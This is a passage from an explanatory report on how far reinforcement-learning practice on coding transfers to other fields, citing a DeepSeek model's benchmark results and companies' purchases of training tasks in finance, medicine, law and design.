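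*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model whose reinforcement learning environments were mainly for coding and office work. DeepSeek reports that the model matches leading closed models on standard agent tests, but it still trails much larger models on scientific agent tasks that need expert knowledge. Ord would expect this pattern, but the model's size may also explain it. Before any reinforcement learning, it scored 42.3% on a test of factual knowledge, compared with 55.2% for the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

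The range of tasks companies buy is indirect evidence that transfer is limited. Kourabi and Patel report that the companies order tasks in finance, medicine, law and chip design, and have begun to spend more on photography, music and design. If practice at coding carried over well to those fields, the companies would have less need for separate tasks in each. But they may buy the extra tasks even for small gains, since $1,000 for a task is little compared with the cost of training a leading model.
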